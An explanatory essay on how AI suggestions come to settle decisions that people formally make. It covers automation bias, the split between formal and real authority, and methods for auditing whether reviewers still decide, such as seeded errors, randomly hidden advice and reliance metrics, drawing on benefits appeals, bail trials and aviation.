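# When AI Suggestions Become the Decision: How Often People Accept Them Unexamined, and What Keeps People Deciding

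## What does it mean for a suggestion to become the decision?

Many computer systems advise people and leave the decision to them. A hospital program warns a doctor that two drugs interact, a risk model assigns a score to a family's file, a language model drafts a letter, and a coding agent (an AI system that edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task) requests approval before deleting a folder. These are all advisory outputs, meaning suggestions, scores, drafts or warnings that have no effect until a person accepts or acts on them. Organisations using these systems usually present the person as the safeguard, but whether the person works as a safeguard depends on how often they would do anything other than accept the output.

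Unemployment appeals in Nevada show how this works. When a claimant appeals a ruling on benefits, a state employee called a referee holds a hearing and writes a decision. In September 2023 the state began working with Google on software to speed up the process. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the software compares the hearing transcript with earlier cases and with state and federal law, then produces a recommended decision. The referee verifies the findings and the cited law before issuing the final ruling. Officials told The Nevada Independent that the tool could produce a ruling in five minutes, compared with 10 minutes to several hours without AI, and that human review could add 10 to 30 minutes.

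A hypothetical caseworker at the end of a similar process has a draft on her screen that denies a claim and cites a statute. She did not attend the hearing, the employer's documents are in another system, and thirty more drafts are waiting. She has every right to reject this one, but finding a reason to do so would require the transcript and most of an hour. She has ten minutes, so she signs it.

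A referee who ran the hearing can check a draft much better than someone who didn't, because she heard the testimony and can notice when the draft leaves some of it out, though their signatures look the same.

### Formal and real authority

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Their model explains how one person can hold formal authority while another holds real authority. The caseworker has formal authority but lacks real authority.

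A superior and a subordinate must choose one project from several that look alike at the start. The superior holds the formal authority. She learns what the projects are worth with probability E, at a cost g(E) that climbs ever more steeply as E rises. The subordinate learns the same thing with probability e. If she knows the payoffs, she picks her favourite project and earns B, whatever he proposed. If only he knows them, she takes his proposal, since a blind pick of her own could turn out far worse. His favourite earns her αB on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well his preferences match hers. If neither knows anything, they do nothing. Her expected payoff is:

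E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

The middle term covers the cases in which she has the formal right to decide but he makes the choice. They occur with probability (1 − E)·e. With illustrative values of 0.1 for E and 0.9 for e, she chooses the project 10 per cent of the time and he chooses it 81 per cent of the time. Differentiating with respect to E shows that she will look for information herself up to the point where g′(E) = B(1 − eα). The right-hand side is smaller when the subordinate is better informed or has preferences closer to hers, so she looks less.

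The fit with software is imperfect. A drafting program has no career to advance, so α has to stand for something else, such as how good its recommendations are by the caseworker's own standards. And a benefits office that lacks information cannot just do nothing, because the claimant needs an answer. But the central result still applies: whoever holds the relevant information effectively decides, even when someone else signs. Aghion and Tirole name overload and urgency among the conditions that give subordinates real authority. They give the example of outside members of a thesis jury who wait for the finished document before getting involved and then usually have to accept it.

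Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, applies much the same reasoning to machines. A pilot can lose authority to a decision aid when its workings are too complex for the pilot to judge the result. Olson cites a study of a flight-planning aid that sometimes failed to account for where hazardous weather was heading. Pilots often followed its risky suggestions, even though they had full legal responsibility for the flight.

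The name for this situation, in which the system's output settles the outcome although a person formally decides, is de facto delegation.

### Names for the ways it goes wrong

De facto delegation concerns who settled the outcome, while unexamined acceptance means that a person accepted an output without the checking that could have led them to reject it. The two usually occur together, but either can occur alone. A reviewer might study every line of a draft but have nothing to compare it with, so the draft still determines the outcome even though the reviewer examined it. A clerk might sign a file without reading it in an office where a colleague rechecks every file. The clerk has then accepted the file unexamined, but the office has not delegated the decision.

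Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated output over contrary information or one's own checking. It produces two kinds of error, which *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) illustrates with examples from aviation. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when a pilot following an automated checklist shuts down one engine while the cockpit instruments show that the other is on fire. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a pilot lets the aircraft drift off its altitude because the autopilot gave no alert, even though the altimeter reading does not match the flight plan. Complacency is a related problem in which people detect malfunctions less well when automation is running than when they do the job by hand, as with a pilot who would have caught the same drift while flying manually.

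Over-reliance means following wrong advice, while under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, as when a doctor dismisses a correct warning about a drug interaction. Psychologists have documented a form of under-reliance called algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes often avoid it even when it outperforms them. An override, which is any decision to depart from the system's output, can therefore correct an error or introduce one, so a high override count does not by itself show that people are deciding well.

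Jovchevski and colleagues count a person as showing automation bias only if contrary evidence is within practical reach, given the person's role and a reasonable workload. By that definition, the caseworker is an example of de facto delegation without automation bias. A course on healthy scepticism would do little for her, because it would not give her access to the transcript.

### Approving and vetoing

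Engineers have long described the division of work between people and machines as a series of levels. The best-known version goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people operate undersea vehicles remotely. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) gives a version with ten levels. At level 1 the machine gives no help. At level 2 it offers all the options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 only one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto and then acts. From level 7 upwards it acts first and tells the person less and less, until at level 10 it ignores the person.

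The step from 5 to 6 can be small in practice, although it looks like the point where control changes hands. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) studied the approval side by having 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descent scenarios while responding to air traffic control clearances. Each scenario contained a conflict, either because the clearance held incompatible goals or because the automation was about to carry it out inappropriately. The pilots could refuse the proposed actions but often failed to, especially under time pressure, because they had not detected the conflict. They were most likely to miss implementation problems when the automation did more than they expected.

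Dekker and Woods studied the human veto by giving working controllers, pilots and dispatchers invented incidents in a future system where aircraft mostly manage their own routes and the controller steps in only for exceptions. Intervening early was hard to justify because little had gone wrong yet and it reduced airspace capacity and added to the controller's workload, but waiting meant taking over in the middle of a deteriorating situation. The study simulated a system that did not exist, so it is better evidence of this dilemma than of how often a veto would fail.

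Both arrangements depend on the person noticing in time that something is wrong. If they do not notice, they approve at level 5 and stay silent at level 6, and the same action goes ahead. The arrangements still differ when nobody is there, because an approval system then does nothing and a veto system acts. Temporal, a company whose software runs long computing jobs, publishes an example of an AI agent that pauses before risky actions and cancels them if the reviewer rejects them or does not answer in time. That protects against an absent reviewer, but not against one who approves everything.

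### Four forms of advice

A single ladder also doesn't show what kind of work the machine has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separate four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can automate one of these heavily and another hardly at all, which affects how hard it is for the user to accept or reject a suggestion.

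To follow a warning that interrupts them, doctors have to stop, reconsider and perhaps choose another drug, while dismissing it takes only a click. The easier mistake is therefore to ignore a warning that was right. When no warning appears, carrying on takes no extra effort, which is how omission errors arise.

People who see a score beside a case still have to do most of the work of deciding. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment with 4,681 families reported to child protection. For a randomly chosen set of these families, the teams that allocate investigations could consult a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would end up in foster care. The teams still had their usual information and still had to reach a decision, so using the score took about as much effort as disregarding it. An employer can easily make disagreeing with the score take more effort by requiring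 staff to write a justification whenever they depart from it but not when they follow it.

A draft that is ready to send favors acceptance much more strongly. TechSpot's *Nevada will use Google's AI to help decide* reports that, under Nevada's plan, a reviewer who agrees with the draft signs off on it. If the reviewer disagrees, someone has to revise the document and the agency investigates what happened. The investigation is a sensible way to find faults in the software, but it also draws attention to each rejection.

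Approving a pending action takes the least effort of all, often a single keystroke, and software can make even that unnecessary. Warlock.js' *Human in the loop*, a guide for programmers who build AI agents, describes a setting that applies one approval to every later use of the same tool in a session, which can mean dozens of actions. A rejection applies only to the current action, and the software prompts the user again next time.

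### Would a wrong answer have got through?

Signing takes so little effort that a signature is weak evidence of who decided, and so is a record of agreement with the AI. Suppose a drafting tool gets 90% of rulings right, the accuracy that Nevada's contract with Google required, according to an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent. Out of 100 drafts, a referee who catches every error signs 90 unchanged and a referee who reads nothing signs all 100, so their records differ only on the ten wrong drafts.

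The central test is therefore whether the outcome would have differed had the advice been wrong, with the case, the person, the deadline and the available information unchanged. If the ruling would have changed to match the wrong draft, the draft determined the decision, but if the person would have stopped it and still reached the right ruling, she was deciding. By this test, a referee can sign a thousand correct drafts in a row and still hold real authority, provided she would have stopped a bad one.

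Whether the invented caseworker would catch an error depends on the kind of error. The same opinion piece reports that during testing, Nevada's tool cited the wrong statutes and failed to draw on all the hearing documents, problems that the agency's director says it has since addressed. The caseworker might well catch a wrong statute, since anyone can look it up, but would almost certainly miss the omission of a document, because only someone who knows the file would notice the gap in the draft.

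Something close to this test happened by accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the staff who screen calls to a child-abuse hotline sometimes saw a miscalculated risk score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that they were more likely to refer a case onward when the displayed score was too low, which suggests that they were using other information to make up for the error, not just ratifying the score. But they had the rest of the referral to go on, and a score, unlike a finished draft, left the decision to them.

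### Deferring to advice that is right

If the draft is correct and the official merely defers to it, the claimant still gets the ruling the law requires, so it is not obvious that anything has gone wrong.

Jovchevski and colleagues think deferring to a system may be rational when it reliably and significantly outperforms people at a task they cannot verify, or could verify only by spending an unreasonable amount of time. In such cases, human intervention may even do harm. They distinguish two failings. In weak automation bias, the person never looks at the contrary evidence, which amounts to negligence in high-stakes work. In strong automation bias, the person considers that evidence but still follows the output, treating the system's judgment as more authoritative than their own.

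Experiments suggest that people sometimes give up their own judgement in favour of an AI's. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in samples. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts dropped their own assessment for the AI's, and 38 of those switches replaced a correct evaluation with a wrong one. The experts may have been unsure, in which case switching was reasonable. Uncertainty is a less likely explanation for the results of a trust game run by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024). Among players who had judged that a partner was very likely to let them down, 6 per cent cooperated without advice, and 44 per cent cooperated when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect.

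Jovchevski and colleagues object to this partly because it involves a loss of autonomy. They imagine a radiologist who sees that a lung nodule has irregular edges, knows that the patient smoked heavily, and judges the nodule probably not benign, but discharges the patient because the software classified it as benign. The radiologist acts against their own belief. Jovchevski and colleagues concede that a radiologist who was unsure, and who trusted the software more for good reasons, would not be inconsistent. But they argue that trust which never adjusts, however many errors the software makes, suggests that the person has stopped revising their beliefs at all.

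Their other argument is that when a decision gravely affects someone, the official owes that person a justification based on the facts of the case. An official who defers to the system can only say that it has usually been reliable. Jovchevski and colleagues develop this argument for cases where contrary evidence was in view, but unlike their first argument, it seems to apply even when the system's advice is correct. A claimant who has rightly lost her benefits can still ask why, and telling her that the software is usually right does not explain the decision in her case.

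An obvious objection is that professionals rely on track records all the time; no doctor re-derives a blood test. Jovchevski and colleagues allow for this, saying that a person may follow the output if they keep "deliberative ownership" of the decision by reflecting critically on the action they endorse. It is hard to say how much reflection that takes, and a blood test is only one input to a diagnosis, whereas a drafted ruling is the entire decision. They also hold that an error is morally worse when a deferring human lets it through than when a machine with explicit authority to decide makes it. This seems too strong as a general claim, since even a reviewer who habitually defers may stop an occasional disaster. It is more persuasive when an agency cites the reviewer's signature as proof that someone used their judgment.

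Some deference comes from the conditions people work under rather than from the individual. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom preferred to use risk-assessment tools even though they did not find them particularly reliable, because using them lowered the professional risk of their decisions. Similarly, the caseworker with ten minutes and no transcript cannot give the claimant reasons because nobody gave her the means to find them, and whoever designed her job is at fault. A critic quoted in Route Fifty's article on food aid, *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), likewise argues that reviewers need to know the limits of the system in front of them and that the agency's officials have to answer for the result.

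## How can one measure whether a person is still deciding?

Most organisations already have one relevant figure, the acceptance rate, which is the share of outputs shown that people accept. Software logs it automatically, but neither a high nor a low rate shows whether people examined the outputs before deciding.

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 suggestions, of which 30 are wrong. Reviewer A rejects exactly those 30. Reviewer B rejects 30 at random, which catches about one of the errors and throws out about 29 good suggestions. Both accept 97% of the suggestions, but A accepts none of the wrong ones, while B accepts about 29 of the 30, or 97% of them.

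The reason is simple arithmetic. If p is the share of suggestions that are wrong, W the share of wrong ones the reviewer accepts and R the share of right ones, then:

acceptance rate = p·W + (1 − p)·R

When p is 0.03, a change in W from 0 to 100% moves the acceptance rate by only three points. A reviewer who became fussier about wording could easily move it more than that. The rate also rises when the tool improves, even if its users behave exactly as before.

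### Right advice and wrong advice

The obvious repair is to work out W and R separately:

wrong-advice acceptance rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ wrong outputs shown

right-advice acceptance rate = right outputs accepted ÷ right outputs shown

Both are necessary. A reviewer who rejects 80% of everything gets the wrong-advice acceptance rate down to 20%, which looks respectable until one notices that the right-advice acceptance rate is 20% too. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a framework for testing how well job candidates work with an AI assistant, borrow a measure from signal detection theory that deals with this:

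d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of errors the person corrects, and F is the share of correct statements they wrongly change. The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Someone who corrects 80% of the errors and wrongly changes 10% of the correct statements has a d′ of about 2.1. The reviewer who rejects 80% of everything and reviewer B both have a d′ of zero.

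Merging the two rates into one figure can hide where an improvement came from. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants correctly overrode it in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them. That difference is well within chance, so there was no sign that the explanations helped people catch errors.

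### What the person would have said anyway

Someone who accepts a wrong answer from an AI may have given up a better one, or may already have believed the wrong one. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that this difference matters ethically as well as statistically, and that acceptance rates cannot reveal it. They therefore ask for the person's own answer first, then show the advice and let the person revise their answer.

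Imagine an official who decides 200 yes-or-no claims in this way:

| First answer | Advice | Claims | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 130 | Right in all 130 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | Right in 30, wrong in 10 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | Right in 12, wrong in 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Wrong in all 10 |

In eight claims the official had the right answer and abandoned it for wrong advice. Goddard and colleagues, in a 2012 review of medical studies, called such cases negative consultations and proposed them as a measure of automation bias. The rate is:

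negative consultation rate = correct first answers abandoned for wrong advice ÷ all cases with advice

Here that is 8 ÷ 200, or 4%. In the experiment with 28 pathology experts, it was about 7%. Earlier medical studies found between 6% and 11%, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a longer analysis of that experiment. The 7% is small partly because its denominator includes every estimate, and in many of those the expert had no correct answer to lose or the AI gave no wrong advice. The invented official had a correct answer and then received wrong advice in only 20 claims, and abandoned the correct answer in 8 of them, or 40%.

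Schemmer and colleagues therefore count only the cases in which a change of mind could have helped or hurt:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

The official scores 30 ÷ 40, or 75%, for relative AI reliance and 12 ÷ 20, or 60%, for relative self-reliance. Both measures leave out the 140 claims in which the first answer and the advice agreed, because agreement doesn't show which one the official relied on. The wrong-advice acceptance rate includes the ten claims where both were wrong, so it comes to 18 ÷ 30, or 60%. The same official's failure rate on the same set of claims can therefore be correctly calculated as 4%, 40% or 60%. Comparing such figures across studies requires checking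 their denominators first.

The official finishes with 172 right answers, or 86%, compared with 75% for the official alone and 85% for the tool alone. Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance as the two together performing better than either does alone, so this result narrowly qualifies, even though eight claimants got wrong decisions in cases the official had first judged correctly.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant judged 16 reviews, first alone and then with AI advice, and the researchers chose the reviews so that the advice was right only half the time. Among participants who saw no explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.59% and relative self-reliance was 71.87%. The researchers took the high self-reliance as a sign that people could tell when the advice was wrong.

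That reading seems too generous. A relative self-reliance of about 72% means that people who started out right switched to wrong advice about 28% of the time. People who started out wrong switched to right advice about 30% of the time. These rates are nearly equal, which looks more like stubbornness than an ability to tell right advice from wrong. A second group, which saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the AI, switched to wrong advice about 31% of the time and to right advice about 39% of the time, so they may have been slightly better at telling the two apart.

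The sum of the two measures is a quick check of whether a person can tell good advice from bad. Anyone who switches at random, however often, will score about 100%, so only the amount above that reflects this ability. The sum is about 101% for the group without explanations, about 108% for the group with them, and 135% for the invented official.

### Asking for an answer first changes the behaviour

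Nearly all research on this subject asks people for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 did this. Four showed the advice from the start, including some that tried both approaches.

Writing down an answer before seeing the AI's advice itself helps prevent unexamined acceptance. People have to look at the case before the advice can frame it, they have something to compare the advice with, and they must go back on a recorded view to accept contrary advice. Designers deliberately use the same step, called cognitive forcing, to make people think before they can use advice, and Raees and Papangelis list it among the interventions that have improved reliance. In an office where the AI's draft arrives first, nobody forms an unaided view. Laboratory figures therefore probably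 understate over-reliance in such an office, though committing to a first answer may also make laboratory participants resist good advice. Most of the participants in these experiments were also novices (in 20 of the 22 studies), and seven studies used a simulated AI.

Rosbach and colleagues tried to make the second answer less dependent on the first by having their pathologists estimate everything unaided, then repeat the task with AI support two weeks later. The gap makes the first answer easier to forget, but people's estimates also change over two weeks without advice, and some will end up near the AI's figure by chance. A comparison group that answered twice without advice would show how much of the movement to discount.

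A workplace can also request first answers in a random subset of cases and compare the final decisions in those cases with the rest. Any systematic difference between the two groups is the effect of asking for a first answer.

### How far an estimate moves

When the answer is a quantity, people can take part of the advice. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

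Suppose a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, the AI's estimate is 60%, and she settles on 55%. The weight is (55 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40), or 0.75, because she moved three-quarters of the way towards the AI's estimate. It would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it completely. According to Rosbach and colleagues, people move about 30% of the way towards outside advice on average, although the figure was about 54% in one study of general practitioners judging cancer risk with an AI. Moving halfway is generally sensible if the advice is sound and independent of one's own estimate.

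The formula has no value when the advice equals the first estimate, and it can give extreme values when the two are close. For example, a pathologist who goes from 59% to 62% after advice of 60% gets a weight of 3. Researchers often clip such values to the range from 0 to 1, which hides cases where the person moved past the advice. One alternative divides the size of the person's movement by that movement plus the remaining distance to the advice. The result always stays between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show the direction of the movement. If the pathologist moved away from the AI's 60% by dropping from 40% to 20%, this measure would be 0.33, the same as if she had moved a third of the way towards the advice.

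Rosbach and colleagues avoided the division by fitting a statistical model that predicts each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's. The AI's estimate carried nearly as much weight as the expert's own, and more when time was short.

No version of the measure shows whether moving was a good idea. In the example, the pathologist was right to move if the true share was 58%, but she should have kept her original estimate if it was 42%. Averages can also mislead. If one pathologist always copies the AI and another always ignores it, their average weight is the same as that of two who always move halfway toward its estimate.

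### Hiding the advice at random

A more direct way to find out whether advice changes decisions is to withhold some of it at random. The organisation generates a recommendation for every case but shows it to the decision-maker only in randomly chosen cases. The decision-maker decides each case once, and the organisation compares how often decisions match the recommendation when people saw it and when they didn't. The match rate without the advice is the agreement that would have occurred anyway, and the difference between the two rates is the effect of showing the advice.

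Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, compared bail decisions made with and without an algorithm's recommendation in a criminal court in Dane County, Wisconsin. Shortly after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and eight or so facts about criminal history to score the risk of missing court, of new crime and of new violent crime, and another formula converts the scores into a recommendation. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. The judge got a printout of the scores and the recommendation in even-numbered cases and decided without them in odd-numbered ones. In both groups the judge had the police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard more from the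 lawyers.

The preliminary data cover 1,891 people. The judge gave signature bonds to about three-quarters of them, 705 in the group with the printout and 705 in the group without it. Imai and colleagues concluded that the printout had little overall impact on the judge's decisions.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used a slightly updated version of the same data to compare each decision with the recommendation for that case. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the recommendation was hidden and 75.5% when it was visible, a rise of 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0. With the printout, the judge was less likely to release people when it recommended cash bail, and also less likely to demand cash when it recommended release. These changes cancelled out in the total, so the two findings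 are compatible.

Without seeing the recommendation, the judge would have disagreed with it in about 30% of cases. Seeing it reduced that disagreement by a little under a fifth, on balance. Most of the agreement was therefore coincidental, and on this evidence the judge was still deciding. An ordinary log would have recorded only that the judge followed the recommendation three times out of four, which could be mistaken for heavy reliance.

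Whether the judge decided any better is harder to establish because of the selective labels problem. When a judge requires cash bail, nobody learns how the arrestee would have behaved if released without it, so nobody can count the unnecessary bail decisions directly. Randomisation gets around part of this problem. The two groups were formed at random, so they should contain about the same proportion of people who would have behaved well on release. Suppose that per 100 arrestees, the judge releases 60 well-behaved people without the printout and 65 with it. The printout has then prevented five unnecessary bail decisions per 100 arrestees. We don't need to know how many would have behaved well in total, because that number is about the same in both groups and cancels out when we compare them. This holds only if the printout affects arrestees solely through the judge's decision.

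Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the accuracy of the judge's decisions. They also estimated that always following the recommendations would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed, so the judge probably did some good by rejecting some of them. They present these results as an illustration based on interim data.

A newer trial in Utah found a somewhat larger shift. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 first arrests in four counties, where judges make the initial decision from a paper file without a hearing. Judges set cash bail against a recommendation to release in 52.7% of cases when they could not see the assessment and 46.1% when they could. By those figures, they released about 20% of the people the instrument favoured releasing when they could not see the recommendation, and about 28% when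 they could. Judges remained much harsher than the instrument even when they saw its recommendation.

If a trial of this kind shows the same judge the tool's scores in half of all cases, the judge may start to assess the other half as the tool would, which would shrink the measured effect. Comparing visible with hidden advice also measures only the advice's overall influence, not what happens when the advice is wrong.

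An experimenter can measure how often advice determines a decision by randomising which advice people see. Suppose an office prepares two drafts for each claim, one granting it and one denying it, and randomly chooses which one the reviewer sees. If reviewers grant 90% of claims after a granting draft and 20% after a denying draft, then the draft determined the outcome in at least 70% of the claims. This is as close as any measurement can come to showing whether a wrong answer would have got through. Trying this on people whose benefits depend on the result would be indefensible, so it belongs in exercises with closed files. Occasionally the advice varies more or less at random by accident, as when hotline staff in Allegheny County saw miscalculated risk scores.

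### Planting known errors

In live work, a milder version of the same idea is to place a known mistake, called a seeded error, among real outputs and see whether the reviewer catches it.

Airport security has done this for many years with a technique called threat image projection. As a screener checks X-rays of passengers' bags, the software occasionally adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to a real bag. The screener is supposed to flag it like any other threat. The software then reveals that the object was never there and records a hit or a miss. The right answer is known in advance, and the test takes place during an ordinary shift, when screeners are as bored as usual. Real bombs are so rare that a screener could spend a whole career without seeing one, so no airport could measure detection by waiting for them. Programmers who use code completion can face similar attention checks.

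Seeding errors also saves an office a great deal of work. If 3% of drafts are wrong, the office would have to recheck about 2,000 from scratch to find 60 natural errors, but it can plant 60 by altering 60 drafts.

Sixty is about the minimum for a useful result. If a reviewer's true miss rate is m, the chance of catching every one of n independent seeds is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for m gives the highest miss rate that a perfect record cannot rule out at the usual 95% confidence:

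upper limit on the miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 60 seeds the limit is 4.9%. So a reviewer who has caught 60 out of 60 may still be missing one error in 20. Peh and colleagues use this formula for a related purpose, to bound how often a candidate could pass a test by sending in the AI's work untouched, and their figures show how little small samples prove:

| Seeds, all caught | Miss rate still possible |
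|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 seeds without a miss. A single miss in 60 raises the limit from about 5% to nearly 8%. Dividing the seeds among reviewers does not help to assess individuals. If 20 reviewers each catch three out of three, their combined record is perfect, but any one of them could still be missing more than half of all errors.

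The arithmetic assumes that the seeds resemble real errors, which is the hardest part to get right. Screeners may learn to recognise the library of fake weapons, and a planted error in a legal draft can be much cruder than anything the software would produce. A test that seeded only wrong statutes could give the caseworker a perfect score even if she missed every omitted document. People searching for something also tend to miss it more often when it is rare, so planting many seeds can make reviewers more alert than usual. Seeds don't measure how often reviewers reject good outputs, so the office has to track that as well.

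A planted error that the reviewer misses must also never take effect. In a benefits office, the software would have to stop the faulty ruling after the official signs it and before it is mailed.

### Time, gaze, edits and reasons

Organisations often look for something cheaper, and software can supply plenty of it.

Viewing time is most useful when it is very short, because someone who spends eight seconds on a six-page ruling can't have read it. Longer times are harder to interpret, since a window can stay open through a phone call and an expert may need less time than a novice to check the same page properly. Rewarding speed would be worse than ignoring it because, as Peh and colleagues observe, a person who sends the AI's output unread will always be the fastest.

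Eye tracking shows which parts of the screen a person looked at, and researchers have used it with radiologists reading mammograms. It can show that someone never looked at the relevant evidence, but not that someone who did look took it in or compared it with the AI's output.

Edits show that the person changed the draft, but the change may be as small as replacing "start" with "commence". Peh and colleagues count purely mechanical edits among the low-effort ways a candidate can disguise copying. A careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong, meanwhile, makes no edits.

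A related signal is survival, the share of accepted text that is still there an hour or a month later. If someone deletes text soon after accepting it, they probably shouldn't have accepted it, or perhaps they always meant to rewrite it. Text may survive because it is good or because nobody looked at it again. Survival is weakest as evidence in documents that people sign, send and never reopen, where unexamined acceptance does the most harm.

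A person's ability to give reasons is better evidence. In the test that Peh and colleagues describe, candidates submit their work, lose access to the AI and then answer short questions about what they submitted. An answer counts as correct if it accurately describes the work, even if the work itself is wrong, so the test distinguishes submitting an error from not knowing what one submitted. They cite a study of programming students in which about a third struggled to explain their own code, including many whose code had passed every test. Still, a person can learn a draft's reasoning just by reading it. The caseworker could explain well why the statute bars the claim without knowing that the employer's documents suggest otherwise. It would be better to ask about the file, such as what evidence favoured the claimant and where it is.

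Surveys of trust are the least informative measure. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed collected subjective ratings such as confidence or trust, and they conclude that these ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. People can distrust a system and still follow it because they have no time to do anything else.

### A practical audit

Each method covers a gap left by another, so a serious audit needs several. For an office that handles 6,000 AI-drafted rulings in a quarter, it might go like this:

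1. Draw 300 finished cases at random and have independent specialists decide them again from the original file and the recording of the hearing. This gives the tool's error rate and both acceptance rates. If 3% of drafts are wrong, the sample will contain only about nine bad ones, and even a perfect record on nine leaves a miss rate of 28% possible.
2. Plant at least 60 seeds of each important kind of error, such as wrong statutes and omitted documents. Build them by damaging drafts that specialists have already confirmed to be correct, and intercept any that get through.
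3. Hide the draft in a random tenth of cases and compare how often the rulings match it with how often they match when reviewers can see it. If agreement is near the Dane County level, 600 hidden drafts will give a standard error of about two points.
4. In a small random subset, collect the reviewer's own answer before showing the draft, and calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Check whether final rulings in this subset differ from the others.
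5. Question reviewers about a few randomly chosen rulings soon after they sign, with the draft out of sight. Use viewing times and edits only to find places that deserve a closer look.

The hidden drafts take the most staff time, because somebody has to decide each of those claims from scratch. For 600 claims, that could take 600 hours. These cases also show how well staff decide without help. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, recommend repeating such "AI-off" assessments and dividing the change in performance by the time elapsed. A negative figure would mean that skills are fading. They have tried the measure only in a computer simulation, but the calculation is simple enough for any office to use. The office should also repeat the seeding whenever the model changes, since a new model may make different mistakes.

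Every measure except the comparison between hidden and visible drafts depends on knowing the right answer, and even that comparison can't show whether the draft's influence was good or bad without it. The specialists who supply the answers should not see the draft or the signed ruling, because the draft may sway them too. Two specialists should decide each case separately, and the audit should report how often they differed. If they disagree about 8% of claims, an estimated error rate of 3% means very little. Reversals by a higher court are a poor substitute for the specialists' answers, because they come only from cases that someone had the money and stamina to pursue. For some outputs, such as the tone of a letter, there may be no right answer. An audit can then measure how much the AI influenced people, but not whether they were wrong to follow it.

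Suppose that in the audit, reviewers catch 58 of 60 wrong statutes but only nine of 60 omitted documents, and their rulings match the draft 72% of the time when it is hidden and 96% when it is visible. These reviewers are still checking the law, but they are accepting the draft's account of the facts instead of deciding for themselves. More time with only the draft would not help them, because the missing documents are in the file.

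## What do autopilots and driver assistance show?

By the early 1990s, aviation psychologists were planting failures in automated systems to study how people responded, and much of the vocabulary in this subject comes from their experiments. The cockpit is a good place to study advice because different systems leave the pilot with quite different jobs.

An autopilot moves the controls itself. The pilot selects a heading, an altitude or a whole route and then watches whether the aircraft follows it. A flight director does similar calculations but doesn't move the controls. It displays steering cues, often a pair of bars, and the pilot flies by hand to stay lined up with them. A pilot who follows the bars faithfully is physically busy but may contribute nothing to the choice of path. A cockpit warning leaves the pilot more to decide, including whether the problem is real and what to do about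 it.

With the autopilot on, the pilot's main remaining job is to notice departures from the plan, which almost never happen. The Flight Safety Foundation (1989) criticized this as "a classic vigilance task".

### The job left over

The best-known argument about such jobs comes from the psychologist Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about chemical plants and similar industrial processes. She observes that designers automate because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave the operator whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. That usually means watching the system and taking over when it fails.

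Bainbridge thinks people are badly suited to both. Research on vigilance going back to 1950 found that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

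Taking over is also hard, because manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge reports that operators in manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over from a failed automatic system has no such time to prepare, and needs more skill than usual because something has probably gone wrong.

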